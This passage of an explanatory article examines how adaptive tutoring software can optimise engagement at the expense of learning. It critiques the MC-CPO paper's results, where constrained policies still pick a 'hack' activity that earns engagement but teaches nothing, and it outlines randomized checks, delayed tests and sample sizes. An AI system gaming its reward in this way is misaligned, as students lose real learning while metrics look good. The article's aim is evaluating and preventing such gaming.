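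Expert lists make bad choices less likely, but they also limit what the system can discover. After the fixed path achieved the highest mastery score in NamazApp, Askarbekuly and colleagues proposed allowing adaptive choices within an expert-designed path. Clement and colleagues' bandit already worked this way.

### How MC-CPO works

*MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026), short for "mastery-conditioned constrained policy optimization", combines a prerequisite limit with penalties whose weights adjust automatically. The system maximises engagement, and estimated knowledge affects only the limit and the penalties.

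In state *s*, the policy may offer concept *v* only if the student's estimated mastery of every prerequisite is high enough:

allowed(*s*) = { *v* : *K*(*u*) ≥ θ for every prerequisite *u* of *v* }

Here *K*(*u*) is the estimated mastery of concept *u*, and θ is a threshold, set at 0.7 in the larger experiments. Ruth's estimate is 0.93 for equivalent fractions, so the policy can offer her addition. Her estimate for addition is 0.40, so the policy can't yet offer her mixed numbers. Suppose the policy would otherwise choose equivalence, addition and mixed numbers with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The limit changes these probabilities to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.

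Three costs cover faults that the prerequisite limit does not prevent:

- practice without measurable progress
- activities that demand little thought, such as hints or encouragement
- engagement without a rise in estimated mastery

Each cost has a budget. The program looks for the policy with the most engagement that stays within all three budgets, using a formula called a Lagrangian:

*L* = *J* − Σ λ<sub>i</sub>(*C*<sub>i</sub> − *d*<sub>i</sub>)

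*J* is total engagement, *C*<sub>i</sub> is the total for one cost and *d*<sub>i</sub> is the budget for that cost. Each weight λ<sub>i</sub> rises while *C*<sub>i</sub> is above *d*<sub>i</sub> and falls, though never below zero, while *C*<sub>i</sub> is below *d*<sub>i</sub>.

The racing game shows how a budget differs from a fixed weight. Suppose the designers allow one activity in four to teach nothing, and the program changes λ by a tenth of the gap between cost and budget. While the system chooses the game, the cost is 1 and λ rises from 0 by 0.075 at each update. After six updates λ reaches 0.45, and the system switches to the exercise. The cost then drops to 0, so λ falls by 0.025 at each update until the system chooses the game again. In the long run, Ruth gets about one game for every three exercises. A teacher can more easily discuss whether one game in four is reasonable than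 whether a particular weight is.

Olukola and Rahimi measure how badly a policy exploits its reward with a severity index:

severity = (*J* / *J*<sub>0</sub>) × √[(*v*<sub>1</sub>² + *v*<sub>2</sub>² + *v*<sub>3</sub>²) / 3]

*J*<sub>0</sub> is the engagement achieved by an unconstrained policy, and each *v* is a policy's cost divided by the corresponding cost of the unconstrained policy. A policy that keeps 90% of the engagement and halves every cost scores 0.45. The unconstrained policy always scores 1, even if it teaches well, so the index can rank policies within one experiment but cannot measure how harmful any of them is.

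### Testing the claims for MC-CPO

In the two simplest experiments, an activity called "hack" earns 1.0 for engagement but never teaches anything, while the alternative earns 0.6 and can teach. These experiments can show whether an algorithm avoids an activity like "hack", but not how often real courses contain one.

In the experiment with a single decision, MC-CPO almost never chose "hack". The longer experiment had five concepts, each a prerequisite for the next, and five decisions per lesson.

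| Five-decision lesson | Unconstrained | Filtered after training | MC-CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 4.77 | 2.94 | 3.54 |
| Share of choices that were "hack" | 93% | 0% | 30% |

Filtering after training lets the policy learn without limits, then blocks forbidden choices when students use it. Olukola and Rahimi call MC-CPO the better safe policy because it earned more than the filtered one. But a policy that never chooses "hack" can earn at most 2.94 here, so all of MC-CPO's extra engagement came from choosing "hack", which it was supposed to avoid.

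A fixed penalty would probably have done better. With the weights Olukola and Rahimi chose for their penalised policy, "hack" earns 0 in this lesson and teaching a new concept earns 0.3 on average, so the best policy would always teach. They list the penalised policy among the methods they compared, but they report no results for it in these two experiments.

The MC-CPO paper also proves that filtering can be worse than training within the limits. In its single-decision experiment, the filter blocked the "hack" activity and earned almost no reward. A filter that chose the best remaining activity would have earned 0.6, the same as MC-CPO. Training within the limits has a clearer advantage when activities build on each other. A policy trained without the limits may learn to assign a dull warm-up because it unlocks a popular game. If a filter then blocks the game, students still get the warm-up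 but not the game.

The larger experiments used neural-network policies and simulated students. With 15 concepts, MC-CPO reduced engagement by 5.5% and an unscaled version of the severity index by 36%. The unconstrained, penalised and filtered policies had identical results. Olukola and Rahimi explain that they had applied the same filter to the unconstrained policy during evaluation, so this experiment could not show what filtering does. With 25 concepts, penalties with weights from 0.05 to 5.0 also produced identical results. The researchers attribute this to tiny changes in mastery at each step, but the results would also be identical if the penalty never affected training.

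They then built simulations from the records of two mathematics platforms, Junyi Academy in Taiwan and the Chinese platform behind the XES3G5M dataset. The last row of the table applies the index formula above to the published averages.

| MC-CPO compared with the unconstrained policy | Junyi Academy | XES3G5M |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | −3.1% | −7.0% |
| Severity, unscaled version | −18.4% | −39.8% |
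| Estimated mastery gain | +18.3% | +54.0% |
| Runs that met all three budgets | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Severity, on the scale where unconstrained is 1 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The budgets were loose. Each was 90% of the unconstrained policy's cost, and the check allowed 10% above that, so a run passed if it cut every cost by 1%. On Junyi, one cost rose, one stayed the same and one fell by 7%.

No student on either platform received activities from MC-CPO. The mastery gains are simulated estimates from the same kind of model that determines whether prerequisites are met, so they are not independent evidence of learning, although Olukola and Rahimi present them that way. The XES3G5M results for the unconstrained policy match those from the earlier 15-concept simulation in every column, even though the concepts and prerequisites were supposed to be different. The results may therefore depend little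 on the XES3G5M records.

Errors in the mastery estimates are the main practical danger. Olukola and Rahimi added random noise to the estimates when they ran the trained policy, and the policy lost less than 0.4% of its engagement. Random errors partly cancel out, but errors caused by a wrong guess rate do not. A lucky guess could lift Ruth's addition estimate past 0.70, and the limit would then let her start mixed numbers. An estimate that is too low holds a student back. The researchers acknowledge that slower learners would have fewer activities to choose from for longer.

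They also report that engagement without learning is common in real use. In 26.5% of interactions on Junyi and 3.1% in XES3G5M, students answered correctly but their measured mastery did not rise. These rates come from about 541,000 interactions, not the 21 million mentioned in the paper's abstract.

Ordinary practice also produces right answers without upgrades. If a platform raises a student's level after every third right answer, two out of three right answers bring no upgrade, even when the teaching works perfectly. A student reviewing a mastered topic can't earn an upgrade at all. For XES3G5M, the researchers calculated mastery as a moving average of right answers. That average rises after almost every right answer, so their method nearly guarantees a low rate of right answers without a gain in mastery. Neither figure shows that the software increased engagement at the expense of learning.

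### A routine for checking the proxy

Before launch, designers can try a policy on several student models, as in the robust evaluation matrix. After launch, they need evidence from real students. A workable check has five parts.

**A randomly chosen comparison group** keeps the previous policy or a teacher's usual sequence. Comparing this month with last month is not enough. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Khan Academy's tutoring measures improved during the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays, probably because the students who kept working were more motivated. The software should assign each student to one policy for the whole period. Most of Khan Academy's experiments assign each chat separately, which gives more data but lets one student use both versions, so a later test score cannot be credited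 to either.

**A sample of students takes a delayed test** without help, at least a few weeks after practice. Oreopoulos and colleagues used a second lesson for this and planned 15 to 20 minutes for the test. They also asked about a topic each student had not practised, which helps separate the effect of practice from general mathematical skill.

**Held-out questions** are not used in the exercises, the training data or the reward, so the policy cannot teach to the test. Duolingo keeps a large pool of items written by its learning experts for its Learning Quiz.

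**Results by prior attainment** can reveal harm that is hidden in the average. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations in a trial of Gemini in Sierra Leone. The gain rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation increase in students' starting scores, so a student who started one standard deviation below average would gain about 0.06, and a student who started one above would gain about 0.45.

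**A stopping rule** written before the results arrive keeps a team from explaining away a bad test score because its proxy looks good. The rule below uses the 95% confidence interval for the difference in delayed-test scores. It assumes the proxy has risen and the designers hoped for a gain of 0.15 standard deviations.

| Confidence interval | What the designers do |
|---|---|
| Entirely below zero | Return all students to the previous policy |
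| Includes zero but not 0.15 | Stop training on the proxy and look for the cause |
| Includes both zero and 0.15 | Keep the policy on trial and test more students |
| Entirely above zero | Extend the policy, but keep a comparison group |

For example, the share of correct next answers might rise from 62% to 70% while the test difference is −0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.08. The proxy has improved, but the interval excludes the gain this improvement was supposed to predict, so the designers would stop training on the proxy.

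The check has to continue after launch because students adapt. Udeshi and colleagues found that whenever they made their tutor less likely to give away answers, students soon discovered new ways to get them, and some of the improvement disappeared. Repeating the check also makes false alarms more likely. Designers who test new students every term at the 5% level have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm in five terms, so they should use a stricter level for each check.

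### How many students the check needs

For two equal groups, the number of students needed in each is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For *d* = 0.15, the answer is about 700 students in each group.

An effect of 0.15 would move an average student from the 50th to the 56th percentile. The gain in the Taipei Python course was the same size. The Hechinger Report describes it as equivalent to six to nine months of schooling, a conversion that Chung called "not a perfect estimate".

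| Design | Students in each group |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of students, effect of 0.15 | 700 |
| The same, with an earlier test that has a correlation of 0.7 with the delayed one | 360 |
| Random assignment of students, effect of 0.07 | 3,200 |
| Random assignment of whole classes of 25, effect of 0.15 | 3,200 |

The last row assumes that 15% of the variation in scores lies between classes. Students in one class share a teacher, so each additional classmate adds less information than a student from another class would. The Sierra Leone trial had 1,763 students but only 48 classes, and the interval around its estimated effect ran from 0.03 to 0.49. A trial with that much uncertainty would detect an effect of 0.15 only about a quarter of the time. Adaptive software can usually avoid this problem by assigning students individually instead of by class.

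If 70% of invited students take the test, a provider has to invite 2,000 to get 1,400 scores. At 20 minutes each, those 1,400 students spend about 470 hours on the test. Assuming supervision and marking cost $10 per invited student, the test costs the provider $20,000. Oreopoulos and Low put the price of Khan Academy with its AI tutor at roughly $15 per student per year. At that price, the test would cost less than 1% of the income from 200,000 students, but two-thirds of the income from 2,000.

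These numbers are for a single comparison across all students. Detecting a difference of 0.15 in the effect between the weaker and stronger halves takes four times as many students. A small provider could pool data from several terms or run a joint test with other providers.

### What providers had published by 2026

Khan Academy has published the most detail about its routine checks. Its main measure for practice exercises is next-item correctness, the share of students who, after using the AI tutor Khanmigo, correctly answer another question on the same skill without its help. A typical experiment lasts one or two weeks. Over five months, Udeshi and colleagues ran more than 40 experiments, and next-item correctness rose by 10%.

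Success on the next question without help is a better measure than success with help, but it still comes from the same session. It also leaves out students who ask for help again or stop. Suppose 100 students try the next question alone and 60 get it right. If a new version leads 20 weaker students to ask for more help, and only 4 of them would have been right alone, the score rises from 60% to 70% (56 out of 80), although nobody has learned more.

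The team also uses a language model to classify students' messages and track whether they reason through a problem or just ask for the answer. One change cut the rate at which the tutor gave away answers by 86% but lowered the reasoning measure by 18%. The researchers suspect that students who no longer got answers kept asking for them. They handle such conflicts by ranking their measures. A change may slightly worsen secondary measures, such as response time, but it needs a justification to worsen the main ones. A rise in server errors can end an experiment early.

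Khan Academy adopts a change if it has more than a 95% chance of being better than the current version and does no harm on the other measures it watches. With about 20 tests in six months, one useless change would probably pass by chance.

Oreopoulos and Low's two-year trial includes the outside test that these experiments lack. It used MAP, a mathematics test that the district already gave every term, so students sat no extra tests. Being assigned to the programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Khan Academy's own commentary, *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy in math intervention*, emphasises 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. The lower figures better indicate what a school gains by adopting the programme, because they include students who left it. The trial tested the programme as a whole,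 so it cannot show whether the changes that raised next-item correctness also raised MAP scores.

Google has used both quick and slower measures of learning. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with the mathematics platform Eedi in UK schools, which measured how students did on second attempts and on the first question of the next unit. In Sierra Leone, an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests given before and after the programme, and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

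OpenAI tested ChatGPT's study mode with more than 300 college students. Its *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports scores about 15% higher in microeconomics with study mode than with ordinary online resources, but no clear difference in neuroscience. OpenAI has since developed a set of measures that tracks students' conversations over time and can include outside tests and exam scores. A study with nearly 20,000 Estonian students was under way in March 2026. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not yet published long-term results. According to the Stanford SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*, the company calls existing research "early and mixed" and expects some answers to take years.

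Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is sceptical of a company that creates a new measure to show that its product works. The concern is fair for scores based on conversations, because a company can raise them by changing how its chatbot talks. Independent exams are harder to influence, and Duolingo uses independent language tests in its effectiveness studies.

### Privacy and testing time

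Evaluating a policy with a delayed test requires linking each student's score to their practice records. Deleting every identifier before the records are linked makes this impossible. Removing only the names may not protect students, because the combined record can still identify a child. A school can replace names with random study numbers and keep the list that matches names to numbers, so the provider receives scores without names. In Sierra Leone, the researchers obtained consent from parents and teachers and agreement from students, and removed personal details from conversations before analysing them.

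Teachers may also object to another test, since it takes time from lessons. The provider can avoid this by using an exam the school already gives, if it covers what the software teaches. Otherwise, different students can answer different parts of a larger test. If 40 questions are divided evenly among 1,400 students, with ten each, every question still gets 350 answers. The shorter test gives a less reliable score for each student, so the provider may need a larger sample, and nobody should use the scores to grade students.
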